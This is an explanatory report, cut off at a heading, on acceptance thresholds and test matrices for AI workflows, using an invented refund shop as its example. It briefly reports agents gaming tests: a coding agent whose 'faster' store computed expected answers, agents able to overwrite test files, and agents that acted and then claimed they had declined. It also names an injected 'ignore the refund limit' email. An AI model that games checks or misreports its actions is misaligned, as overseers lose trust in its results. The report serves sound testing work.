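# Acceptance thresholds and test matrices for AI workflows, and why finite tests cannot establish universal safety

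## What an AI workflow is and how it is tested

An AI workflow is a process in which one or more AI models read inputs, call tools and take actions towards a business outcome, such as answering a support request or paying an invoice. An organisation usually tests a workflow on prepared situations before letting it act on real customers and real money. Acceptance testing is the part of this testing used to decide whether to release the workflow. The organisation sets an acceptance threshold, which is the result the workflow must reach, and compares the test results with it. Testers can arrange the tests in a test matrix, a table with kinds of case on one axis and the workflow's tasks or conditions on the other, to see what the tests cover and what they miss.

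Manufacturers and software engineers used acceptance tests long before AI models could call tools. These tests are harder to design for AI workflows because the same input can lead to different actions on different runs, and nobody can list in advance everything a customer might write. For the same reasons, passing a test supports only claims about the stated conditions, not about safety in general.

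### From a model to a workflow

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. When a shop employee asks one whether the returns policy covers a cracked kettle, a wrong answer does harm only if somebody relies on it. This happens easily. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite the Air Canada chatbot that gave out inaccurate information about bereavement fares. In a workflow, the model's output can trigger an action directly, so money may be transferred before anyone reads the output.

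Much of a workflow therefore lies outside the model. Tools are the programs the model can call, such as an order lookup or a payment service. Permissions determine which calls are allowed. Stored data includes the order records, the text of the policy and any notes the workflow keeps from earlier conversations. The work also runs in several steps, each building on the last, so an early mistake can affect later steps. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The model presents the procedure as current, and a technician accepts it and carries out the wrong repair, yet no single component appears to have failed.

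The number of steps also affects how often a workflow succeeds. If each of five steps succeeded 99% of the time and failures were independent, the whole workflow would succeed about 95% of the time (0.99^5 ≈ 0.951). But independence is a poor assumption here. Pan and colleagues point to experiments in which agents (AI systems that choose their own steps and tool calls) tended to fail together when they ran on the same model. Multiplying the success rates of the steps then gives the wrong rate for the whole workflow, so testers have to run the complete chain.

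Repeated runs of a workflow can differ even when the input message is the same. A language model writes its output piece by piece and usually draws each piece at random from a weighted set of candidates, so two runs may differ in wording and occasionally in which tool the model calls. Conditions outside the model can also change between runs. For example, a payment service may time out, or a colleague may edit the order record.

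A live AI system includes much more than its model, as companies find when they replace the model. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports on an October survey by the technology news site VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of the respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a production system in the past 12 months while keeping the application around it. Of those, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of engineering beyond the change of model, and only 13% called it almost effortless.

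### The refund workflow

This report uses the invented example of an online shop that handles refund requests with an AI workflow. The workflow reads the customer's message, looks up the order and applies the shop's policy. It pays refunds of up to $200 if they are claimed within 30 days of delivery, and passes larger or later claims to a person.

The shop also has two prohibited actions, which the workflow must never take, whatever a message asks and whatever the benefit. They are changing the payee account, which receives the refund, and revealing another customer's data.

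The workflow handles 50,000 requests a month. In about 1,000 of them, or 2%, the requester presses for a prohibited action. An honest customer whose bank account has closed may ask for the same thing as a thief, and the same rule applies to both.

Gibson (2026), in *Before an AI agent gets authority, make it pass a failure test*, describes a refund agent that successfully finds the order, checks the policy and prepares the payment in a demonstration. Real refund processes also involve harder cases, such as a customer submitting the same request twice, an order system outage, or an email with instructions to ignore the refund limit.

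### Test cases, trials and graders

Five terms describe any test of such a workflow.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the refund workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Test case | A starting situation, an input and a stated condition for passing | An $80 lamp arrived broken 12 days ago and the customer asks for the money back; the trial passes if the payment ledger shows one refund of $80 to the original account |
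| Trial | One run of the workflow that counts once in the statistics | The lamp case, run once on a fresh copy of the order database |
| Grader | The program, model or person that decides whether a trial passed | A script that compares the ledger before and after the run |
| Failure rate | The probability that a trial fails under stated conditions | One lamp refund in 200 goes wrong while all the shop's systems are working |
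| Operating conditions | The inputs, users, tools, data and attackers that the workflow meets in real use, and how often it meets each | 50,000 requests a month, about 1,000 of which press for a prohibited action |

Because runs differ, one test case usually needs more than one trial. If the workflow mishandles the lamp case one time in ten, a single trial will miss the fault nine times out of ten. More trials of the lamp case make the fault more likely to appear, but they don't test how the workflow handles a customer with a different problem. For that, the shop needs more cases: normal, boundary, missing-data, adversarial and prohibited-action ones.

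The grader needs access to more than the reply. A workflow can write "your refund is on its way" when the ledger holds no payment, or refuse to change the payee account after a tool call has already changed it. The software company Red Hat advises testers to check the final output, the agent's tool calls, and any changes to files and databases. It describes a coding agent that has to fix a failing test. The agent tries to look up the documentation, gets an error, and writes a plausible patch anyway. The test now passes, so a grader that sees only the result will record a success. The fault is visible only in the trace, the step-by-step log of the run.

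A good pass condition may also require the workflow to stop. Pan and colleagues consider a system reliable when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and hands the matter to a human. In the refund example, the workflow passes the trial for a $350 claim only if the claim reaches a member of staff. If it paid the claim itself, it would fail, even if the customer deserved the money.

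A failure rate means little without the operating conditions behind it. Suppose the workflow fails on 0.1% of ordinary requests and 10% of requests that press for a prohibited action. In a usual month, it receives 49,000 ordinary requests and 1,000 of the other kind, so it fails 49 + 100 = 149 times, a rate of about 0.3%. If word of a weakness spreads and requests that press for a prohibited action rise to 5,000 out of the same 50,000, the unchanged workflow fails 45 + 500 = 545 times, a rate of about 1.1%, which is more than triple the earlier one.

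### How this differs from a public benchmark

A public benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which many developers score their models, often as a percentage of correct answers. Such a score can help the shop choose a model, but it is a weak basis for releasing the refund workflow because the benchmark does not cover the $200 limit, the shop's order database or the messages its customers send.

Pan and colleagues distinguish capability from reliability. Average accuracy on a benchmark measures capability. A claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, documented evidence and an "operational envelope", their term for the users, inputs, tools and hostile conditions that the claim covers. The shop has to supply all three itself. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released for public comment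 in August, offers a four-stage method for tailoring assessments to an organisation's own objectives. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.

A plain average also doesn't show what kinds of errors occurred. If a workflow scores 98%, the other 2% could be refunds that arrive a day late or refunds that go to a thief's account. Each counts as one error, but the shop cares far more about the stolen refunds.

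A benchmark score describes a model, and several companies can use the same score, but a workflow result describes only one configuration of model, instructions, tools, permissions and policy. When any of these changes, Pan and colleagues want the organisation to document the change and retest everything affected, because the earlier evidence may no longer hold. If the shop raises its limit from $200 to $300, its old test results for amounts around $200 are out of date, even if the model is the same.

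Tests that an organisation writes for itself can still miss serious failures. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells a case from the computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent made a key-value store, a simple kind of database, roughly six times faster, but the new version no longer stored data. It passed its tests because the test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated each expected answer on request.

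Stoica and his colleagues separate two faults in that story. There is a "requirement gap" when the written requirements leave out something that people want. In this case, nobody had written that the database must keep whatever users put into it. The "model gap" is the difference between the conditions that the tests assume and those in real use, where values follow no such pattern. ("Model" here means a picture of the environment, not an AI model.) Both gaps could easily occur in the refund workflow. If the written policy omits the words "once per order", a workflow that pays a duplicate request breaks no written rule. If every test runs with the order system up, the results don't show what happens when it goes down.

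### Failures after a passed test

VentureBeat asked companies about such failures several times in 2026. In June it asked whether, in the past 12 months, the respondent's organisation had deployed an agent or a feature using a large language model that passed its internal evaluations but then caused a customer-facing failure. The failures could be incorrect outputs, broken workflows or what VentureBeat calls quality incidents. *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports that half of the 157 respondents, all from organisations with 100 or more employees, said yes, and a quarter had seen more than one such failure. Another 36% reported none, 8% ran no evaluations before release, and 6% did not track causes closely enough to know. Excluding the 8% that ran no evaluations, about 54% reported a failure.

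Later surveys also found failures after testing, but their figures vary. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) covers the August survey of 140 respondents. Among those whose organisations run evaluations before release, 61% reported at least one customer-facing failure after a pass. For October, *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) reports that 42% of those who test said failures had slipped past testing. Only about half of these said the failures reached customers, or roughly a fifth of the firms that test. Kota also puts the usual range across VentureBeat's surveys at 42% to 52%, which is below August's 61%. The samples and measures changed too much between surveys for these differences to show a trend.

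All of these numbers are rough. Respondents described their own firms, and nobody checked their accounts against incident records. The June and August samples were self-selected, and August's came from VentureBeat's readers and panel members. Even a random sample of 157 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, and self-selection adds an error of unknown size. The 50% is also a share of firms rather than releases. A company answers yes whether one release in a hundred went wrong or all of them did, so the 50% can't be converted into a failure rate. Some firms may also undercount, because monitoring that tracks only whether an agent is functioning doesn't detect wrong answers that arrive promptly. In the June survey, 51% of respondents said their live monitoring was of this kind, while 23% said theirs checks whether the agent's answers are right.

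A measured result avoids the problems of self-reports but answers a narrower question. The AgentSWE study gave programming agents 25 tasks and recorded 50 attempts at creating an agent. According to Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* (2026), systems that scored above 90 points on the example tests averaged 9.9 on tests they had not seen, and 20 of the 50 attempts scored zero. This was partly because some solutions fitted the examples too closely and others failed to run. The study shows how far a score can fall when the test cases change, but it involved no customers, so it does not measure how often a workflow that passed its tests fails in business use.

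### Three questions about a pass

Suppose the shop has tested its refund workflow. Its managers have three questions to settle, and answering the first does not answer the other two, though it is easy to assume that it does.

The shop determines whether a workflow passed by comparing its test results with the thresholds, so two people with the same files should reach the same answer.

How much the shop learns from a pass depends on how many trials it ran, how closely the cases resemble its 50,000 monthly requests, and whether the grader could have spotted a changed payee account. If one workflow passes after 20 trials and another after 2,000, the shop knows much more about the second.

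When deciding whether to release the workflow, the shop's managers have to weigh things that the trials do not measure, such as the cost of paying the wrong person, the time staff would need to stop a faulty workflow, and how many mistakes the present process makes. Some companies already separate this decision from the test result. Plumb reports that, among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, the share expecting to keep human approval for the agents' changes to live systems rose from 20% in July to 42% in August. Reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% over the same period.

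## Building the test matrix from normal and boundary cases

A test matrix is a table that helps the shop choose its test cases. Each cell has its own cases, number of trials and acceptance threshold. An empty cell shows a gap that would be hard to notice in a long list.

### Tasks, conditions and harms

To build the matrix, the shop lists tasks, conditions and harms. The tasks are what the workflow does: find the order, apply the policy, pay, pass a claim to a person and reply. The conditions are facts that differ between requests, such as the amount, the time since delivery and the payment method. The harms are outcomes the shop wants to prevent, such as paying twice, refusing a valid claim or sending one customer's address to another.

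The table below gives the number of cases in the shop's first draft for each task and each of five kinds of case. A dash means the testers decided the cell needs no cases and wrote down why.

| Task | Normal | Boundary | Missing-data | Adversarial | Prohibited-action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the order | 12 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Apply the policy | 20 | 9 | 3 | 4 | – |
| Pay the refund | 15 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
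| Pass the claim to a person | 8 | 0 | 2 | 1 | – |
| Reply to the customer | 12 | – | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The three zeros are gaps. The shop has no case in which the payment service stops responding during a refund, none in which a claim of $200.01 must go to staff, and none that checks whether a reply reveals another customer's data. The last three kinds of case need their own methods, while normal and boundary cases come more directly from the shop's order history and written policy.

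The list of harms provides a second check, because each harm needs at least one test case that fails if the harm occurs. *Statement 26* of the Australian government's standard for AI systems likewise advises agencies to trace test cases to requirements, design and risks to find gaps. *Statement 27* requires them to have people verify that the test design is correct, consistent and complete. This human review matters even more if a language model drafts the cases.

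Even a full matrix covers only what is on the lists. If nobody thinks to list partial refunds as a condition, the matrix will have no cell for them, so the omission won't show up as an empty cell.

### Dividing the inputs into groups

Testers can't run every possible request, so they divide the inputs into groups that the workflow should treat alike and test a few members of each. This method is called equivalence partitioning. Dividing claims at the refund policy's two limits, $200 and day 30, gives four groups, and the workflow may pay claims in only one of them. An $80 claim on day 12 and a $95 claim on day 20 both belong to that group, so under the policy either can stand in for the other.

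The method assumes that the members of a group are interchangeable. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, writes that testers of conventional software usually assume any two cases from a group should be equally good at revealing a given error. For AI systems, Wiesbrock asks testers to keep splitting the groups until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one.

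The four policy groups would probably not meet that standard. A one-line message about a broken lamp and a six-paragraph message about three different orders may both deserve an $80 refund, but the workflow could easily mishandle the longer one more often. The shop therefore also has to divide its cases by features the policy ignores, such as message length, language and the number of orders mentioned. Wiesbrock admits that testers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources, but considers a rough division better than none.

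### Normal cases and the operational profile

Normal cases are the requests the workflow handles every day. The shop could invent them, but with a random sample of real requests it can also estimate how often the workflow will fail in use.

Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, defined a program's operational profile as its inputs and their relative frequencies. They told testers to choose cases in proportion to those frequencies. For the refund workflow, the profile is the mix of its 50,000 monthly requests, and the simplest way to match it is to draw past requests at random.

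Testers who use the wrong mix of cases get the wrong rate, even if they grade every case correctly. Wiesbrock's example is a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 90.7%. Both testers could have found this figure by weighting their cat and dog results by the real proportions.

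The shop can use the same correction. Suppose 10% of its requests concern part of an order and the rest concern whole orders. It runs 300 trials of each kind, drawing requests at random within each group. The workflow fails 15 of the part-order trials (5%) and 3 of the whole-order trials (1%). The raw failure rate is 18 in 600, or 3%. Weighted by each kind's share of real requests, the rate is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.4%.

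Hand-picked scenarios don't allow this calculation, because nobody knows what share of real requests each one represents. If an experienced clerk writes ten awkward requests and the workflow fails three, the shop has failures to investigate but can't conclude that the workflow fails 30% of the time. Musa and Ackerman likewise separate finding faults from judging whether software is good enough to move on. In one of their examples, testers cut out repetitive cases to find faults faster, and Musa and Ackerman expected the software to fail half as often in use as it did in testing. They could make that adjustment only because they had an estimate of how much the selection sped up failures.

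Random samples have the opposite weakness, since they contain few rare cases. Of 500 requests drawn from the shop's records, only about 10 would involve a customer pressing for a prohibited action, and perhaps none would be for exactly $200.00. The shop needs both kinds of test and has to keep their results separate.

Past records are also an imperfect guide. They come from customers who were writing to human staff, and people may write differently to an AI system. Requests in December may not resemble those in June. The clerk's original decision may also have been wrong, so the shop has to check it before using it as the correct answer.

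When testers have few records, they can build a model of the operating conditions instead. Wiesbrock's method, developed for systems that detect obstacles on railway tracks, starts with a structured list of what can occur, such as types of track, signals and weather. Testers then specify how common each value is and how the values depend on one another. Skiers, for example, are unlikely in hot, dry regions. An algorithm uses this information to calculate a probability for every combination, and testers draw their cases from that distribution. They can also use the model to re-weight old results if the old tests include every combination with a non-negligible probability.

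A shop could model amounts, delivery dates and payment methods this way. The wording of customers' messages would be much harder to model than the weather, because messages can be worded in too many ways to fit a short list of values.

Even with the model, testers also need to look at each group separately. Wiesbrock describes a detector that is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, which roughly meets the overall requirement even though the detector misses people with dark skin at twice the permitted rate.

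### Boundary cases

Boundary cases lie at or just beside a limit. Faults are especially common there in conventional software because a program usually applies a limit through a comparison, which is easy to get slightly wrong. If a programmer writes "less than 200" instead of "at most 200", the program handles every amount correctly except $200.00. A tester who tried 1,000 random amounts between $1.00 and $400.00 would have only about a 2.5% chance of testing $200.00.

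| Boundary case | Required outcome | A fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| $199.99, day 10 | Pay | A limit set slightly too low |
| $200.00, day 10 | Pay | "Less than" in place of "at most" |
| $200.01, day 10 | Pass to a person | Cents dropped before the comparison |
| $80, day 30 | Pay | Delivery day counted as day 1 |
| $80, day 31 | Pass to a person | Counting started a day late |

The day cases depend on which time zone the workflow uses. Suppose a customer in New York receives a lamp at 3 p.m. on June 1 and asks for a refund at 9 p.m. on July 1. By New York dates, this is day 30. In UTC, the standard time that many computer systems use, the request arrives at 1 a.m. on July 2, which is day 31, so a workflow that uses UTC rejects a valid claim.

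The error can also go the other way. A lamp delivered at 9 p.m. on June 1 in New York is delivered on June 2 in UTC. If the customer claims at 10 a.m. on July 2, the claim is on day 31 in New York but day 30 in UTC, so a workflow that uses UTC pays a late claim. The shop has to choose a time zone before anyone can say which outcome is correct.

With partial refunds, whether a claim is within the limit can depend on earlier refunds. Suppose a customer buys two chairs for $130 each, claims $130 on Monday because one is broken, and claims $130 for the other on Wednesday. Each claim is below the $200 limit, but together they total $260. The policy doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each payment or to the whole order. If the shop applies it to the whole order, the test matrix needs new boundary cases. For example, after an earlier refund of $120 on the same order, the workflow should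 pay a claim for $80.00 but pass a claim for $80.01 to a person.

The tools also have limits that aren't in the policy, which testers find by reading the tools' documentation. For example, if the order lookup returns at most 50 items, an order with 51 items is a boundary case.

How many times to run each case depends on what enforces the limit. If ordinary code in the payment service blocks any refund over $200, the service should give the same answer each time. If the language model reads the policy and does the comparison, the shop needs repeated trials.

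### Requests that mean the same thing

A language model can also fail far from any visible limit, because it responds to the whole text of a message. A change of wording that a clerk would ignore may lead it to a different action. For example, an $80 claim on day 12 is in the middle of its policy group, but the workflow might pay the claim when it is worded one way and reject it when it is worded another.

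*Read and Ignore* (2026) tested AI agents without an assigned goal in simulated public services. In an education setting, the small model Qwen2.5-7B generated a statement that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, 0% with one rewording, and 100% with another. The rewording pilot had only 80 runs across two models, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

*KairosAgent* (2026), a study of a forecasting system, found much less sensitivity to wording. Rewording the system's instructions on tool use changed its accuracy by at most 1.95 percentage points in three subject areas, with no consistent direction. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a broader study of 15 models on two benchmarks, found that even much more accurate models remained brittle when testers rephrased the prompts.

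The shop can't assume either result for its own workflow, so it has to reword the messages in some of its normal and boundary cases and compare the outcomes. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. They change an input in a known way and check whether the new output follows a rule linking it to the original output. For example, a reworded refund request should lead to the same payment. The method is useful when testers can't easily say what the correct output should be. ISO/IEC's *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020) describe this difficulty as the main challenge in testing such systems.

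The rewording must keep the facts the same. If "$80" becomes "a bit under a hundred dollars", the correct outcome may change. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that use tools, used a language model to score about 50 pairs of original and altered texts for each of four kinds of change. None of the sampled pairs had lost its original intent, though changes to parameter descriptions scored slightly lower than the rest (parameters are the details an agent passes to a tool). A person at the shop can make the same check on a sample.

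A good result applies only to the rewordings the testers tried. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested models on 262 reworded prompts and states that its results support robustness to those rewrites but not to arbitrary ones.

### Combinations of conditions

Some faults appear only when several conditions coincide. Suppose the shop picks six conditions, or factors, and gives each one four values.

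| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Amount claimed | $80; $200.00; $200.01; $350 |
| Day of the claim | 5; 30; 31; 90 |
| Earlier refunds on the order | None; one partial; two partial; full |
| Payment method | Credit card; debit card; bank transfer; gift card |
| Reason | Broken; wrong item; part missing; changed mind |
| Message | One line; several paragraphs; angry; in Spanish |

Testing every combination would take 4⁶ = 4,096 cases, before any repeated trials. Pairwise testing needs far fewer because it only requires each value of a factor to appear at least once with each value of every other factor. For example, $200.01 must appear with a gift card and with a Spanish message, but not necessarily in the same case.

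Six factors with four values each form 15 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, which makes 240 in all. Each test case covers one combination from each pair, so the shop needs at least 240 ÷ 15 = 16 cases to cover all 240.

With six factors of four values each, however, 16 cases are not quite enough to cover every pair of values. Each pair would have to occur exactly once, and any given case would share its value for each factor with three other cases. Those three would have to be different for each factor, because a case that matched on two factors would repeat a pair. Six factors would therefore require 6 × 3 = 18 other cases, but there are only 15. Sixteen cases can cover at most five factors with four values each, and a sixth requires a few more.

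The table of cases is a covering array. IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing* explains that tools can build near-minimal arrays and leave out impossible combinations, such as a $350 refund on an order paid for with one gift card when the shop sells gift cards only up to $100. Covering arrays avoid more tests as the number of factors grows. A book chapter also titled *Combinatorial Testing* gives the example of 20 factors with five values each, which have about 95 trillion combinations but need as few as 45 pairwise tests.

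The case for testing pairs rests on studies of conventional software. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors caused most of the failures in its studies, and that nearly all involved no more than six. But pairwise testing can miss a fault that requires three factors, such as a workflow that pays twice only if the order has one partial refund, the customer used a gift card and the message is in Spanish. The workflow's six factors have 1,280 three-way combinations of values, and a set of 20 cases can cover at most 400 of them, less than a third. LogiGear Magazine reports estimates that pairwise testing could find anywhere from 50% to 97% of faults.

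NIST suggests testing combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance. With only six factors, testing every six-way combination requires running all 4,096 cases.

The argument is even weaker for AI workflows. In conventional software, a combination that triggers a fault usually does so every time, but an AI workflow may fail on it only in some runs. Four sample messages also can't represent everything customers write.

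The failure rate on a pairwise set is also not an estimate of the failure rate in use, because the set gives rare and common values similar weight. Wiesbrock warns that such sets are unrepresentative for this reason. In the refund example, half the cases might involve claims over the limit, even if hardly any real requests do.

### What to write down for each case

A case needs enough detail for two people to agree on whether a trial passed. The five fields below provide that detail for the customer with two broken chairs, assuming the shop applies the $200 limit to the whole order.

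| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Starting facts | Two chairs at $130 each, delivered 9 days ago; the ledger shows a $130 refund for one of them; the customer now reports that the other is broken too |
| Required outcome | The new claim is in the staff queue, with the order number and the earlier refund |
| Permitted variation | Any polite and accurate reply; the workflow may check the order and the ledger in either order |
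| Forbidden effects | Any new payment, change of payee account or change to another customer's records |
| Evidence needed | The ledger, customer records and staff queue before and after the run, and the log of tool calls |

Mistakes in these fields can make a good workflow look bad. τ-bench is a public benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and shop customers, much like the refund workflow. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found errors in its tasks that capped scores at roughly 70% for the airline and 92% for the shop.

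The reviewers found too little detail in 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 shop instructions. In one kind of task, for example, the simulated customer asked to pay with "the credit card" while having two on file, and the grader accepted only one of them. Some required outcomes, such as exchanging an item for an identical one, broke the benchmark's own policy.

The tests also allowed too little variation. In one airline task, an agent had to change a flight, a passenger and the baggage. The policy allowed these steps in several orders, but the answer key listed only one. After Cuadron and colleagues corrected the airline tasks and clarified the instructions, GPT-5's score rose from 45.3% to 78.9%. A shop that saw only the lower score might have rejected a suitable model.

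### Judging the final state

The grader should judge a trial by the final state of the systems, because an agent can promise a refund that the ledger doesn't show. *𝜏³-Bench*, the current version of Sierra's τ-bench, grades its banking tasks by whether the agent made the correct updates to a simulated database.

Success on τ-bench also depends heavily on actions that change records. Cuadron and colleagues compared agents' runs with reference solutions and found that each additional difference in the number of record-changing actions cut the odds of success by 55% to 96%, depending on the model and the task set. For lookups, the reduction was between 1% and 19%. Part of this gap exists because τ-bench grades the state of the database. The gap still matches what matters to the shop, which loses money on an extra refund but little on an extra order lookup.

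A check of the final state can be faulty. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. These tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counted an unchanged database as success. The idle agent did better than one based on GPT-4o, which solved 35%.

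The refund workflow could have the same problem. For a $350 claim, the correct result includes no payment, so a grader that checks only the ledger would pass a workflow that had crashed. If 45 of 100 cases require no payment, a workflow that is switched off would score 45%. The grader also has to check that the claim is in the staff queue.

Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in outcome validity, so a positive result did not reliably show that the agent had completed the task. Seven had flaws in task validity, so an agent could succeed without the ability under test, or fail despite having it. SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, let agents overwrite its test files, so an agent could score 100% without solving anything. That figure shows what an agent could gain from the flaw, not how much real agents had gained. OSWorld, which tests the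 use of computer programs, had outdated checks because websites had changed since its release, and this lowered one agent's score on browser tasks by 28 percentage points.

To avoid such errors, Zhu and colleagues recommend that graders accept every valid final state and also check records that should stay the same. In the refund workflow, the grader would confirm the $80 payment and check that the payee account and other customers' records had not changed.

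Developers have since corrected some of these benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues revised the cybersecurity benchmark CVE-Bench, removing an overestimate of 33 percentage points. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks as having known faults, and Princeton HAL now offers a cleaned set of the other 26. Sierra added corrections from Amazon, Anthropic and others to 𝜏³-Bench, which has more than 75 task fixes according to EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit. Sierra did not say in its announcement whether an idle agent still passes the impossible tasks.

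Replacing a faulty benchmark doesn't always help. SWE-bench Verified uses tests to grade models' repairs to real software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the reviewed tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The company recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in that benchmark were broken too.

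Newer benchmarks can build in some protection from the start. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a benchmark that follows the checklist from Zhu and colleagues. It keeps the working agent away from the held-out test data, has a separate agent calculate the score, and uses a third to look for cheating. The third agent's judgements were first checked against those of people.

Before testing the workflow, the shop can test its graders on runs from a program that does nothing, one that pays every claim, and one that promises refunds without paying them. The graders should fail each program on every case it handles wrongly. If a language model does some of the grading, people should also grade a representative sample of the same trials, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* recommends for automated scoring. A grader that passes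 failed trials makes the measured failure rate too low, and running more trials with the same grader does not correct the error.

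## Missing-data, adversarial and prohibited-action cases

In most normal and boundary cases, the shop's records are complete and its customers are honest. The other three columns of the matrix cover requests where the records are incomplete, the customer is dishonest, or the workflow could take an action the shop has prohibited.

In a missing-data case, a fact the workflow needs is missing or unreliable. In an adversarial case, someone is trying to make the workflow misbehave. In a prohibited-action case, a request or situation gives the workflow a reason to take a prohibited action, which in this example means changing the payee account or revealing another customer's data.

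### Classifying and counting a case

A missing-data case is defined by the state of the records, an adversarial case by somebody's intentions, and a prohibited-action case by the action involved, so one case can meet more than one definition.

| Situation | Missing data | Adversarial | Prohibited action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer with three recent orders doesn't say which one is broken | Yes | No | No |
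| A thief claims $190 for a kettle that works | No | Yes | No |
| An honest customer whose bank account has closed asks for a new payee account | No | No | Yes |
| A forged email in a customer's name asks for a new payee account | No | Yes | Yes |

The shop should still count the forged email only once. It can put each case in a single column and record any other kind that applies as a tag. A case with an attacker goes in the adversarial column, because a thief who fails with one email can send another, and linked attempts must be counted differently. Any other case that involves a prohibited action goes in the prohibited-action column, even if data are also missing.

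The grader checks every trial in every column for prohibited actions. If the forged email gets the payee account changed, the shop records one failure in the adversarial column and adds the change to a separate list of prohibited actions. A payee account change during a normal trial goes on the same list. Without the list, that change would look like one ordinary error among hundreds of normal trials.

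### Missing data: ask, stop or hand over

The right response depends on what is wrong with the data and on who can put it right.

| Problem | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| A field is absent | The customer has three recent orders and doesn't say which one is broken | Ask the customer |
| Records contradict each other | For a claim on July 4, the carrier's record shows delivery on June 1 and the shop's own record shows June 9 | Hand the claim to a person |
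| Data are out of date | The workflow has last night's copy of the ledger, which lacks a refund paid this morning | Read the live ledger, and stop if it is unavailable |
| A tool fails | The payment service times out after receiving an instruction to pay | Check the ledger before trying again, and hand over if the ledger doesn't settle it |
| The question has no answer | The customer asks when the lamp will be back in stock, and the supplier has given no date | Say that the shop doesn't know |

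The contradictory dates matter because the claim is on day 33 by the carrier's record and day 25 by the shop's, and only one of these allows a refund. The customer's word can't settle which date is right, because the customer wants the money. The timeout is dangerous because the payment may have gone through before the connection failed, so a workflow that tries again could pay twice.

Gibson points out that handing a problem over to an unattended inbox is not effective oversight, because a person has to receive the problem, understand it and have time to act. In at least some trials, the shop should therefore check that an employee opens the claim in time, not only that it reaches the staff queue.

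The opposite fault is stopping too often. A workflow that hands over all 50,000 monthly requests never pays the wrong person, but it is useless. A milder example is asking for an order number from a customer who has only ever placed one order. To catch this fault, the shop can pair each missing-data case with the same request with the missing fact included, which the workflow should finish without asking anything.

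*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of such twin tasks in 42 simulated environments. In one task of each pair, the agent had everything it needed. In the other, a single change, such as a detail missing from the request, two records that disagreed or a broken tool, meant that the agent should refuse or ask a question. An agent got credit for a pair only if it handled both tasks correctly, so always acting or always refusing would score zero, and choosing at random would score at most 25%.

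The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and the weakest, GPT-4o, got 33.0%. On average the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out but only 59.1% of those they should have declined. Conflicting evidence was the hardest problem, with 28% of pairs correct, while a lack of suitable tools was the easiest, with 67%. The shop's two delivery dates are an example of conflicting evidence.

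Three of the study's findings bear on refunds. The models held back about as often when a mistake would change records (58.5%) as when the task only asked for information (61.8%), so a model may not be more careful when it is about to move money. When the problem emerged during the run, 74% of the failures occurred after a tool had returned evidence of it. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it took the action and then told the user it had declined, so a grader that reads only the reply would pass those runs.

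In another 17.8% of those runs, the agent took no action but never said it was stopping. Liu and colleagues counted these as failures. The shop should do the same, since a customer who hears nothing will probably write again.

Language models wrote the benchmark's tasks, although three human reviewers judged 94% to 98% of a sample to be well designed. Each of the 17 models attempted each task once, and the set does not include the newest models of late 2026.

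Warning a model about missing information may not stop it from acting without that information. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) withheld from three agents the evidence that would have justified an action, and they acted anyway in 23, 20 and 23 of 43 cases. With an explicit warning about the missing support, they acted in 21, 20 and 21, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Changing what the tools return can help more, depending on the model. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents questions with no answer. An ordinary search tool returned irrelevant passages, and many agents copied an answer from them. When the tool instead returned a refusal with a reason, three of the agents (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5) declined to answer 83.7% of the time on average, up from 24.4%. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 hardly changed, going from 1.4% to 3.2%. An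 instruction in the prompt worked better for them, but only got them to 17.3%.

The shop could apply this by making its order lookup return "no matching order" instead of the nearest match. The shop would then have to test the change with its own model.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

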